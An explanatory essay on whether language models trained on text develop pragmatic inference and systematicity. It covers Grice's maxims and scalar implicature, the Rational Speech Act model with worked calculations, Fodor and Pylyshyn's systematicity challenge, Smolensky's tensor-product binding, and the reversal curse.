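# Whether pragmatic inference and systematicity emerge in language models trained on text

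## What are pragmatic inference and systematicity?

Pragmatic inference is working out what a speaker means from the literal meaning of their words. On hearing that some students passed an exam, most people conclude that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if every student had passed. Systematicity means that the ability to understand a sentence comes with the ability to understand related ones. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary", for example, can also understand "Mary loves John". Linguists, philosophers and psychologists first studied both abilities in people. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't write rules for "some" or "loves" into them, but train them on text with a prediction task. Researchers therefore have to test whether the two abilities emerge from this training, and if so, when and in what form.

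### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how such a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. After "To be or not to", for example, a well-trained network gives "be" a high probability. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. Some models, such as BERT, instead fill in a missing word and can use the text on both sides of it.

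This first and largest stage is pretraining, and the result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In post-training, developers train the model further on example prompts with good replies, and then on people's rankings of its replies. The difference between the stages matters here because these rankings can teach pragmatics. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) opens with the question "Have you seen my phone?", which an early model answered by saying that yes, it had. A person might say "it's in your bag". Anyone who ranks the second reply above the first is teaching the model some pragmatics, whether or not they think of it that way.

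Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts with a fixed list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates that list using the surrounding tokens. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and do much of the updating. Each head computes how much a token should draw on each of the others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a head can carry information from "class" to "it". A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that a researcher trains afterwards to read one kind of information from the hidden states, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

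### What speakers imply

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) treated talk as a cooperative activity, similar to two people mending a car. His cooperative principle is that each participant contributes what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He placed four groups of maxims under this principle.

Quantity means giving as much information as the exchange needs and no more. Someone who answers "How do you prefer your tea?" with "In a cup" has given too little. Quality means not saying what you believe to be false or have no evidence for, so "I live on the moon" is a breach. Relation means being relevant, and "I know your name" is not a relevant answer to "What games do you know?" These three exchanges come from a test for children that *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) adapted for small language models.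 Manner means being clear, brief and orderly. Grice's example is a reviewer who writes that Miss X produced a series of sounds closely matching the score of "Home Sweet Home" instead of writing that she sang it.

Readers of that review assume that the reviewer had a reason for avoiding the word "sang", most obviously that the singing was dreadful. Grice coined the term implicature for a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it. A speaker can produce an implicature without breaking a maxim. If a stranded driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner, she implies that the garage may well be open, since otherwise her remark would be irrelevant. Implicatures can also arise when two maxims conflict. If a man planning a trip asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France", the answer is less informative than he needs,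 probably because the speaker does not know the town and will not guess.

The step from "some" to "not all" also rests on Quantity. Kissine and De Brabanter (2023), in *Pragmatic responses to under-informative some-statements are not scalar implicatures*, set out the reasoning for a basketball player who scored some of his shots. For the exam it goes like this:

1. The speaker is trying to be as informative as the conversation requires, without asserting anything she lacks evidence for.
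2. "All the students passed" is the stronger statement. If it is true, "some students passed" is true as well, but not the other way round.
3. If she believed that all had passed, choosing the weaker sentence would have made no sense. So she does not believe that all passed.
4. She knows how the students did.
5. So she believes that not all of them passed.

The first three steps show only that the speaker does not believe that everyone passed. The conclusion that she believes not everyone passed also depends on step 4, which adds that she has an opinion on the matter. If she has marked half the papers, the listener may be able to conclude only that she does not believe that everyone passed, which is close to the South of France case. The argument also assumes that the listener cares whether everyone passed. If he only wants to know whether the exam was passable at all, "some" is informative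 enough.

Grice held that a listener must be able to reconstruct a conversational implicature by an argument of this sort, but not that listeners actually go through the argument. There is evidence that in one common test they don't. Kissine and De Brabanter showed people a picture in which all the items had some property, with a sentence saying that some did. Many rejected the sentence, but the paraphrases they then chose indicated that they had not explicitly had "some but not all" in mind. Responses also vary with the format of the question. In an earlier experiment by Geurts and Pouscoulous, which Kissine and De Brabanter review, 34% of responses treated such a sentence as false, while 62% accepted the "not all" inference when the experimenters asked about it directly. So a model does not have to run through the five steps to match human behaviour, and the behaviour it has to match depends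 on how the question is asked.

Grice distinguished generalized implicatures, which a form of words normally carries, from particularized ones, which depend on the occasion. "Some" carries a kind of generalized implicature called a scalar implicature. These arise from pairs of words where the stronger entails the weaker, and using the weaker suggests that the stronger does not hold, so "some" suggests "not all". "Or" works similarly. "Bill will visit France or Germany" suggests that he will not visit both. Neither suggestion is part of the literal meaning, because a speaker can withdraw it without contradicting herself, as in "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do" (*Implicature*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) takes "Some places nail them for tax" from recorded telephone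 conversations and adds a follow-up that cancels the implicature: "I think they all do that now."

What a reply implies can depend on the question and on what the listener knows about the world. In an example from Ruis and colleagues, "I wore gloves" means no as a reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?", because gloves prevent fingerprints. It also means no as a reply to "Weren't your hands cold?", because gloves keep hands warm. As a reply to "What did you wear?", it implies neither. This difference probably matters for a system that learns from text, which could learn to associate "some" with "not all" but would find no single word in the fingerprints exchange to associate with the answer. Even for "some", the association would not be enough if the system still inferred "not all" after the speaker had cancelled the implicature.

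### Systematicity and thematic roles

Proponents of systematicity claim that the ability to think that John loves Mary comes with the ability to think that Mary loves John because both sentences consist of the same words in a different arrangement. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that being able to think that John loves Mary does not, however, bring with it the ability to think that whales are mammals. According to Millière and Buckner, critics argued in 1988 that a neural network either fails to capture systematicity or captures it only by implementing a symbolic system.

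A system that had memorized each sentence separately would handle both a sentence and its variant without being systematic. This is far-fetched for people, but it is a serious possibility for a model trained on trillions of words, because that text will contain many sentences along with their variants. Researchers therefore test compositional generalization, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. For example, they might let a word appear only as a subject during training, then test the model on sentences where it is the object.

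Handling both sentences also requires telling them apart. They differ in their thematic roles, or who did what to whom. In "the tiger punched the panther", an example from *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the tiger is the agent, the one who acts, and the panther is the patient, the one affected. The roles stay the same in the passive "the panther was punched by the tiger", but they swap in "the panther punched the tiger", which has the same grammar as the original. Neither word order nor grammatical subject is enough on its own to identify the agent, so a reader has to combine them. Often, though, a reader can work out the roles without attending to the grammar, as anyone who knows about boys and balls can with "the ball was kicked by the boy". For this reason, Denning and colleagues used sentences in which either party could plausibly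 be the agent, such as a lawyer saving an author.

### Three things called reversal

Swapping the roles in "the dog bit the man" (aRb) gives "the man bit the dog" (bRa). The two sentences describe different events, and accepting the first gives no reason to accept the second.

A fact can also be reversed without changing its meaning. If Anna is Tom's teacher, it does follow that Tom is Anna's pupil. In the notation of *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), aRb becomes bR<sup>−1</sup>a, where R<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse relation. The reversal curse is a failure to make this kind of inference from facts learned in training. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that models trained on statements linking a name to a description could not produce the name when given the description.

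The remaining sense concerns only word order. "The dog bit the man" run backwards is "man the bit dog the", which describes no event. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train models on backwards text as well as normal text, leaving chosen pieces such as names intact. Short examples make the senses harder to tell apart. "John loves Mary" run backwards is "Mary loves John", which is also the sentence with the roles swapped.

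### What "built in" and "emergence" mean

Whether these abilities were built into a language model depends on what "built in" means. A designer can give a system explicit symbols and rules, such as a slot for the agent, a slot for the patient and an operation that fills them. Standard transformers have none of these. But a designer also has to choose an architecture, and every architecture makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Attention is not designed specifically for agents or implicatures, but it lets a word draw directly on another word far away, which presumably helps with both. Developers can also train a network of any design directly on the task, for example by pairing sentences with the correct role labels and training the network to reproduce them. A base model has no explicit rules for roles or implicatures and has not been deliberately trained on them, but its architecture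 always affects which patterns it learns easily.

An ability emerges from exposure if it appears under word prediction alone, without examples labelled for it. Denning and colleagues apply this strictly, leaving out models tuned on human feedback because people's preferences are information beyond the distribution of words and sentence structures. The ability need not be sudden or mysterious. Millière and Buckner point out that plausible chess moves from a language model are less impressive given the thousands of game transcripts in its training text. The same caution applies to pragmatics, because people online often explain what they meant, and some of them discuss the inference from "some" to "not all". Learning from such text still counts as exposure, but the boundary between exposure and direct teaching is less clear than the definition suggests.

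### Kinds of evidence

Behaviour is the easiest thing to measure. Ruis and colleagues give a model the same exchange with two endings, "which means no" and "which means yes", and record which version gets the higher probability. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues count a model as recognizing an implicature if it gives the implied statement a higher probability than its negation, and as recognizing a cancellation if that probability then drops. These tests don't show why a model responds as it does, and it can score well through some superficial regularity or badly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Askari and colleagues suspect, for example, that a small model may rank "In a cup" above "With milk" just because that phrase is more common.

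Comparing models trained in different ways can help show where an ability comes from. If a base model fails and its post-trained version succeeds, post-training made the difference, at least to performance on the test. The comparison is less reliable if the models differ in other ways, and companies often do not disclose how they trained theirs. Researchers can get stronger evidence by training small models on text they control. Millière and Buckner cite models that were trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb, yet made verbs agree with distant subjects. The experimenters knew that the training text contained no sentences with distant subjects. These results do not establish whether a much larger model learned the same thing in the same way.

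Internal measurement means examining a model's hidden states and attention heads. Denning and colleagues prefer it to asking a model which noun is the agent, since a wrong answer might only mean that the model cannot handle the word "agent". A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information, but not that the model uses it. To show that, researchers have to intervene on the model's internal states. In one study that Millière and Buckner describe, erasing information about singular and plural from these states made a model worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

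## Why were neural networks thought unable to explain systematicity?

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain why human thought is systematic. They were criticising connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with such networks, and defending the older classical view that thinking consists of operations on symbols, much like running an ordinary computer program. The networks of the time were tiny and nobody had built a transformer, but philosophers still apply the argument to language models because it concerns neural networks in general. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that nobody has answered it.

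According to the argument, people who have one ability also tend to have others that are structurally related to it. A system of symbols produces this pattern by default, but a neural network may or may not produce it. So even if the mind is a neural network, that fact does not explain the pattern.

### The premises

To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a native speaker with someone who has memorized a phrase book. The phrase-book learner might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this except in vocabulary, where a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that the same is true of thoughts, because understanding a sentence presumably involves thinking the thought it expresses. They extend the premise to animals,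 betting that any animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger. They call a mind with such gaps punctate, and hold that no such minds exist.

Critics have offered counterexamples to the strong version of this premise, which covers any individuals and any relation. *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* (Aizawa, 2020) gives a more careful version, on which a person would not be able to think that John loves Mary unless she were also able to think that Mary loves John, and vice versa. Thoughts that share only some parts need not depend on each other in this way, since someone can think that John loves John without having any concept of Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that language is not perfectly regular, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little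 help with the idiom "kicked the bucket". Aizawa suggests that a theory should explain why thought is as systematic as it is, which leaves room for exceptions.

The second premise concerns symbol systems, in which the representation of "John loves the girl" has the symbols for John, loving and the girl as literal parts. If the grammar allows any noun phrase, then a transitive verb, then any noun phrase, it allows "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". As long as each word means the same thing in every position, a speaker who understands the first sentence has everything she needs to understand the rest. Aizawa points out that she could lose the thought that John loves Mary by losing one of its concepts or the way of combining them, and in either case she would also lose the thought that Mary loves John.

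In Fodor and Pylyshyn's picture of a neural network, a unit, or a pattern across several units, stands for a thought, and its connections determine what it activates next. The unit has no parts, even though the label "John loves Mary" that a researcher writes beside it does. A designer can therefore include a unit for John loving Mary without including one for Mary loving John. A network might also infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or, in their example, draw such conclusions only from premises it acquired on Tuesdays.

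Some connectionists had suggested using smaller units, such as one for John as agent and one for Mary as patient, but this doesn't help much. A unit for John as agent is no more related to a unit for John as patient than to a unit for having a handle, so a network could still represent John in one role but not the other. The units also don't show which agent goes with which patient, so "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates exactly the same set as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A designer could add a unit for the agent who loves Mary, but would soon need about as many units as there are sentences.

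### A language of four sentences

Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the argument with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could store it as a rule that puts either name on either side of R, or as a lookup table with four entries, which is probably more efficient for such a small language. A speaker with the rule and a speaker with the table would say and understand the same sentences.

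Suppose every speaker anyone has met can use all four sentences. The rule explains this, because whatever lets a speaker form aRb also lets her form bRa. The table doesn't explain it, because deleting the entry for bRa would leave the other three unchanged. If the table has all four entries, that is only because something outside it supplied them. Fodor and Pylyshyn draw the same contrast between a list, which can contain any items, and a set of sentences that a grammar generates.

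Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why there are no punctate minds, so a network that behaves systematically does not by itself meet their challenge. They never denied that a network could behave this way. A network can implement a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so can run any symbol system. They also foresaw the reply that networks in brains happen to have a bRa unit whenever they have an aRb unit, and answered that this restates the fact without giving the mechanism that enforces it. Goodale and Mascarenhas make the same objection to Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who trained a network to recombine words and presented it as an answer to the challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas also report that the network often fails to behave systematically.

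A speaker's behaviour can still be evidence of how she understands sentences. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) describe the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. A speaker could understand these by knowing the twenty words and a rule for combining them, or by knowing a hundred separate facts. We could find out which by teaching her the sentence Fz, where F is a predicate she knows and z is a new name, and seeing whether she understands Gz and Hz. She should if she knows the rule, but a list of separate facts would give her no way to work them out. The test would not, however, explain why speakers have rules.

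### Binding with numbers

Paul Smolensky gave the best-known connectionist reply, in work he began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes a way for a network to do binding, which means keeping track of which word fills which role, using only patterns of numbers.

A network represents a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Suppose John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1). The simplest way to represent a sentence would be to add up the vectors for its words, but then "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would have the same sum, because John plus Mary and Mary plus John are both (1, 1).

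Smolensky's method gives the roles vectors too. Let agent be (1, 0) and patient be (0, 1). To bind a word to a role, the network multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. This is the tensor product, which mathematicians write as ⊗. Two numbers times two numbers gives four, which fit in a grid with a row for each number of the word and a column for each number of the role:

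- John ⊗ agent has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0).
- Mary ⊗ patient has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

Adding these two grids gives "John loves Mary". For "Mary loves John", the network adds Mary ⊗ agent, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), to John ⊗ patient, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The example leaves out the verb because it is the same in both sentences, but a fuller version would give it its own role.

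| Sentence | Sum of the words | Sum of the word-role products |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (1, 1) | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) |

The two grids differ, and the network can recover the words from them. To find the agent, it multiplies the grid by the agent vector (1, 0). In each row, it multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 0, then adds the results. For "John loves Mary", the first row gives 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 and the second gives 0×1 + 1×0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for John. For "Mary loves John", the rows give 0 and 1, and (0, 1) is the vector for Mary. Multiplying by the patient vector (0, 1) recovers the other person in each case.

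This works because agent times agent is 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 and patient times agent is 0×1 + 1×0 = 0, so multiplying the first grid by agent leaves one John and no Mary. If the roles overlapped, for instance with patient at (0.6, 0.8), the result would be John plus 0.6 of Mary. The network could still recover John exactly by multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead, which gives 1 with agent and 0 with patient. Grids with two columns have room for two independent roles. Smolensky shows that recovery is exact as long as the structure stays within the network's capacity, and deteriorates gradually beyond it.

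With vectors this simple, each cell of the grid is in effect a unit for John as agent or Mary as patient, the kind of unit Fodor and Pylyshyn had dismissed. Smolensky's version improves on such units in two ways. In realistic vectors most of the numbers are not zero, so every cell takes part in many bindings. The same operation also makes all the bindings, so a network that can bind John to the agent role can bind him to the patient role without any extra mechanism. The method also handles the example with John, Mary, Bill and Sally. The network can treat the grid for a whole clause as a filler and bind it to a further role, such as "first clause", which keeps the two couples apart. If it only added all four bindings, retrieving the agent would return a mixture of John and Bill.

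### Does anything guarantee systematicity?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, objected partly to how Smolensky's grid represents the parts of a sentence. Anyone who writes down "John loves Mary" also writes down "John", but the vector for John need not appear as a separate item in the grid until the network multiplies it out again. They doubted that such an "imaginary" constituent could cause anything. Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, replied that the vector for John helps determine the grid's mathematical properties, which can affect what the network does next. That seems right, since the recovery step would give a different result if a different word had gone in.

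Their other objection is harder to answer. In a passage that Hadley quotes, Fodor and McLaughlin grant that Smolensky may be able to wire a network that represents aRb if and only if it represents bRa. But they say he could equally wire one that represents aRb if and only if it represents zSq, or *The Last of the Mohicans*. The architecture is "absolutely indifferent" between these. Smolensky's network is therefore systematic because he designed it that way, not because it is a network.

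The 1988 dilemma was that networks either fail to account for systematicity or merely implement a symbol system. Fodor and McLaughlin sharpened it by arguing that a network merely implements a symbol system if the explanation of its systematicity relies on processes that respond to the parts of a representation. Connectionists responded with many models, but Niklasson and van Gelder wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) that they knew of no major classicist who had conceded in print that any of them succeeded.

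Smolensky replied that classicists get systematicity "by assuming it", since a symbol system is systematic by definition. Hadley, who quotes this reply, finds it a little unfair because one can at least imagine the sort of algorithm classicists have in mind. But he argues that their case is damaged by the fact that a system with the symbols a, R and b also needs processes that build and use combinations of them before it can represent bRa. If classicists may assume that suitable processes exist, connectionists may assume suitable wiring, since evolution could have produced either.

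Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* that Aizawa had made a similar objection more concrete. In Aizawa's example, a machine has symbols for John, Mary, Jane and some relations. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the three reversed sentences. The machine is not systematic, even though its representations have parts and the meaning of each sentence depends on the parts and their order. Adding a recursive grammar, which can apply its own rules to their results, may guarantee that a machine able to represent a sentence can also represent its negation, and the negation of that, but it does not guarantee that a machine able to represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John".

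Aizawa compares the situation to astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun. Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, could accommodate this only with an extra assumption that tied the two planets' motions to the Sun's. In Copernicus's system, it follows without that assumption because both planets orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does. A connectionist who adds some property to make networks systematic is doing what Ptolemy did. If Aizawa is right about the machine, a classicist who adds a rule that lets every name go in every position is doing the same.

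Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that a symbol system that isn't systematic has to be contrived. Suppose a relation takes three terms, as in "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". The simple rule allows any term in any of the three places. To block some of the orders, a designer has to divide the terms into two classes and write a rule that mentions both, which makes the system strictly more complicated for no apparent reason. This is what they mean when they call symbol systems systematic "by default".

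The reply has some force, but it gives up much of Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that a system with a classical architecture can't represent aRb unless it can represent bRa. On the amended view it can, if its rules are odd enough. Rules that restrict words to certain positions aren't even very odd, since English uses "she" for subjects and "her" for objects. The classical explanation now depends on minds having the simpler rules, and that has to be explained by evolution or learning. If defaults are what count, it is also fair to ask what a network does by default after ordinary training.

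### Degrees of systematicity

To answer that, one needs a way to say how systematic a learner has become. Hadley proposed one in 1994, which Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, use to assess modern tests. It compares the sentences a learner can handle with the ones it met in training, and has three grades:

- **Weak systematicity** covers new combinations of words in positions they have already occupied. After training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", the learner can handle "Mary loves John", having already met Mary as a subject and John as an object.
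- **Quasi-systematicity** extends this to sentences inside other sentences, such as "Jim knows that Mary loves John". Each word in the inner sentence must still have occupied the same position in some simple training sentence.
- **Strong systematicity** covers words in positions they never occupied in training. A learner that has met Mary only as an object can handle her as a subject.

In the language of four sentences, the kind of systematicity a learner needs depends on which sentences it was trained on. A learner that has seen aRa and bRb has seen both names on both sides of R, so it needs only weak systematicity to get aRb and bRa. A learner that has seen aRa and aRb has never seen b on the left, so it needs strong systematicity to get bRa. A learner that has seen all four sentences needs no systematicity, so a perfect score would not be evidence of it.

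Hadley regarded strong systematicity as closest to what adults do, but children may not start there. He reports that, according to the child language researcher David Ingram, children pass through stages that correspond fairly closely to Hadley's levels of systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from Steven Pinker that children never treat a noun phrase differently as subject and as object, which suggests the opposite. If Ingram is right, people acquire at least some of their systematicity, and it is harder to argue that a mind could not exist without it.

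Hadley's grades describe behaviour. Vegner and colleagues distinguish this behavioural systematicity from representational systematicity, which depends on whether the system's internal states have reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, whereas most recent tests measure behaviour, and researchers often infer one from the other without noticing. Psychologists have made the same mistake with animals. In one kind of experiment, an animal sees two identical shapes and then has to choose another identical pair over a mixed pair. Success seemed to show that the animals understood sameness, but other researchers found that some were only responding to how varied the items were.

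Failing a test can also be misleading. A toddler who doesn't look for a hidden toy may know that it still exists but have lost interest. Similarly, one part of a network may have systematic representations that a later part fails to use. So Vegner and colleagues want both tests that a learner cannot pass without the grade of systematicity in question and an examination of the network's internal states. They add that a model that passed such tests without systematic representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge outright. The lookup table is not such a model, because whoever wrote it included the sentences that a proper test would withhold.

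### Would learning from text be an answer?

Nobody designs a language model to be systematic the way Smolensky designed his grids. If a language model became systematic by learning to predict words, would that answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument or support it?

A classicist can say that such a model got its systematicity from its training text, which was written by people who were already systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn described learning in networks as a kind of statistical modelling, in which the weights come to reflect how often things go together in the training material. If writers used half their nouns only as subjects, a network trained on their books would presumably pick up the gap. The trained model then shows that systematic text can produce a systematic network, but it doesn't explain why the writers were systematic. Animals are a further problem for the connectionist, because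 if they are systematic too, they can't have got it from reading. And if researchers look inside the model and find that it binds words to roles, as some later did, then it has the structured representations that the classicists said it would need. McLaughlin (2009) restates this dilemma in *Systematicity redux*, arguing that a network that explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought offers no alternative to one.

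Fodor and Pylyshyn said that classical architecture was the only mechanism known to produce pervasive systematicity. The connectionist's best answer is that learning might be another. A language with 1,000 names and 100 verbs has 100 million sentences of the form "John loves Mary", and no training text is likely to contain them all. A learner that stored sentences as a list would need an entry for each, and the list would be useless for any sentence missing from the text. A learner that represents the 1,100 words separately, along with a way of combining them, can predict sentences it has never seen. If training favours the second solution, a network would have to be contrived to be punctate, for example by training it on doctored text. Goodale and Mascarenhas use the same standard to defend symbol systems against Aizawa.

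Calling a network an "implementation" of a classical theory settles less than it seems to. In a trained network, the learning process would explain where the roles and the rule for combining them came from, which a classical theory takes for granted. The symbolic description might also be only approximately true of the network. Smolensky held that language has useful symbolic descriptions, but that the underlying processes are continuous and more flexible than any set of rules. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that many connectionists had been trying to build structured representations into networks, and that structure could therefore hardly be the main point of disagreement.

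Systematicity learned from text would refute the claim that only a built-in symbol system can produce it. It would not explain why people are systematic, unless people learn in a similar way. Researchers would also have to explain how the network does it. Smolensky warned in 1990 that they would face this task if networks ever learned their own representations of language, because merely observing trained networks had revealed very little. One successful model would not settle the dispute, since Fodor and Pylyshyn always allowed that a network could turn out systematic. Connectionists need to show that networks starting from different random weights all become able to handle bRa after learning aRb, and that they lose this ability only when someone removes the relevant patterns from the text.

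## How could text alone teach what speakers mean?

In pretraining, a language model is given the words people wrote, but rarely a statement of what they meant or which other words they considered. It could still learn something about both, because what people mean affects what they write next, and the model is trained to predict that text. Someone who writes that some students passed an exam will often go on to mention the ones who failed. A model that gives such continuations a high probability will make smaller errors than one that predicts as if "some" gave no information about whether anyone failed. This works only if writers choose their words consistently enough to leave a pattern in the text, and if training on word prediction is enough for the model to learn it.

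### The Rational Speech Act model

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned Grice's ideas into a calculation, which researchers now call the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model. The basic version has three layers, as *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) explains. A literal listener knows only what the words literally mean, a speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener reasons about the speaker's choice:

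- Literal listener: L<sub>0</sub>(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) × P(s)
- Speaker: S<sub>1</sub>(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L<sub>0</sub>(s | u) − C(u)])
- Pragmatic listener: L<sub>1</sub>(s | u) ∝ S<sub>1</sub>(u | s) × P(s)

Here s is a state of the world, u is an utterance, and P(s) is how likely the state is before anyone speaks. The term ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is false. C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as its length. The sign ∝ means the values must still be scaled to add up to 1. The rationality parameter α controls how strongly the speaker prefers informative utterances.

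Suppose that either all the students passed or some but not all of them did, and that the two are equally likely. The speaker knows which is true. She can say only "some passed" or "all passed", and neither has any cost. With α at 1, the calculation goes like this:

1. "Some passed" is true in both states, so a literal listener who hears it gives each state 50%. On hearing "all passed", he is certain that all did.
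2. The speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give to the truth. If all passed, that is 0.5 for "some" and 1 for "all", so she says "some" one time in three. If not all passed, "all" would be false, so she always says "some".
3. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" compares these two figures, 1 and 1/3. The probability that not all passed is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%.

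A speaker who says "some" a third of the time when she knows that everyone passed is not very cooperative. If α is 4, the 0.5 in step 2 becomes 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 1/16, and she says "some" only one time in 17. The pragmatic listener then gives a probability of 17/18, about 94%, to Grice's conclusion that not everyone passed. How confident the listener is in that conclusion depends on how careful he takes the speaker to be, and on the list of alternatives, which the researcher has to supply.

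Frank and Goodman tested the model with sets of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. Suppose a speaker says "blue". If she had meant the circle, she could have said "circle", which fits only one object. No single word picks out the blue square, since "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. With α at 1 and all three objects equally likely beforehand, the model therefore assigns a probability of 60% to the blue square and 40% to the blue circle. Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online, some to choose words as speakers, some to interpret them, and others to judge which objects stood out to begin with. The model's predictions were close to people's judgments.

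### What the model predicts about text

Suppose speakers with α at 1 write reports on 200 exams. Everyone passed in 100 of the exams, and someone failed in the other 100. All 100 reports on the exams with failures say "some". About 33 of the reports on the exams everyone passed also say "some", and the remaining 67 say "all". Three quarters of the reports that say "some" are therefore about exams that someone failed, and the later text in the reports that say "some", such as the date of the resit, will reflect this.

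Suppose the next sentence of each report reveals whether anyone failed. A model that took "some" literally would give each possibility a 50% probability, and its average error would be 1 bit, the same as for guessing a coin toss. A model that gave failure a 75% probability would have an average error of 0.81 bits. If the writers' α were 4, the lowest achievable error would be 0.31 bits. Training reduces this error, so it should push the model towards the pragmatic listener's answer.

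The model can reach the same answer as the third formula without reasoning about speakers. Its training text already reflects the writers' choices, so matching the frequencies in that text is enough. A model that infers "not all" from "some" may therefore have learned only that "some" tends to precede certain continuations.

The right answer varies with the situation, though. If everyone passes in nine exams out of ten, the same calculation gives only a 25% chance that someone failed when the writer says "some" passed, up from 10% beforehand. The answer also depends on whether the writer has marked all the papers. A good predictor has to account for such things, and the text has to contain enough clues to them.

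RSA also starts from the literal meanings of words, which a model trained on text has to work out. Smith, Goodman and Frank (2013), in *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents*, point out that people learning a language face a similar problem, because they learn what words literally mean partly from pragmatic inferences about their use. A learner who mostly meets "some" where "all" would be false might conclude that "some" means "some but not all". Other sentences are evidence against that meaning. For example, when a school announces that it will repeat an exam if some students fail, people still expect a repeat if all of them fail.

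If models learn the pragmatic listener's answer from text, adding an explicit RSA calculation should make little difference. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested this with a game in which one player gives a clue to a number between 0 and 100 on a scale between two opposites. For 70 on the scale from hot to cold, the clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76.3. The best models guessed about as accurately as people, and adding RSA did not significantly improve their accuracy, although it helped models produce clues. This is only weak support for the prediction, because the models had also had post-training, and RSA may have failed to help because their guesses were already too confident.

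### Recovering entailment from text

In the exam example, the literal listener already knew that "all passed" is the stronger statement. A model has to learn this from text, along with many other facts about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) set out to prove that the probabilities of text contain this information if the writers follow certain principles.

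They begin with writers who pick sentences at random from those they believe. For these writers, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), which means they are as likely to follow x with y as to repeat x. Let x be "I have two cats" and y be "I have a cat". Everyone who believes x also believes y, so a writer who has just written x is equally likely to write either one next. The reverse doesn't hold, because some people who write "I have a cat" don't believe they have two, so they can repeat the sentence but can't follow it with "I have two cats".

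Real people don't write down random truths, so Merrill and colleagues then consider what they call Gricean speakers, who weigh the information a text gives the reader against its cost. This is close to the speaker in RSA. For these speakers, the test for whether x entails y is:

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The symbol $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares writing y after x with stopping after x, and the right side compares repeating y with stopping after y. The second y on the right is redundant, so that ratio shows how often these writers add y when it gives no new information. If the ratio on the left is the same, y is also redundant after x, which means that x entails y.

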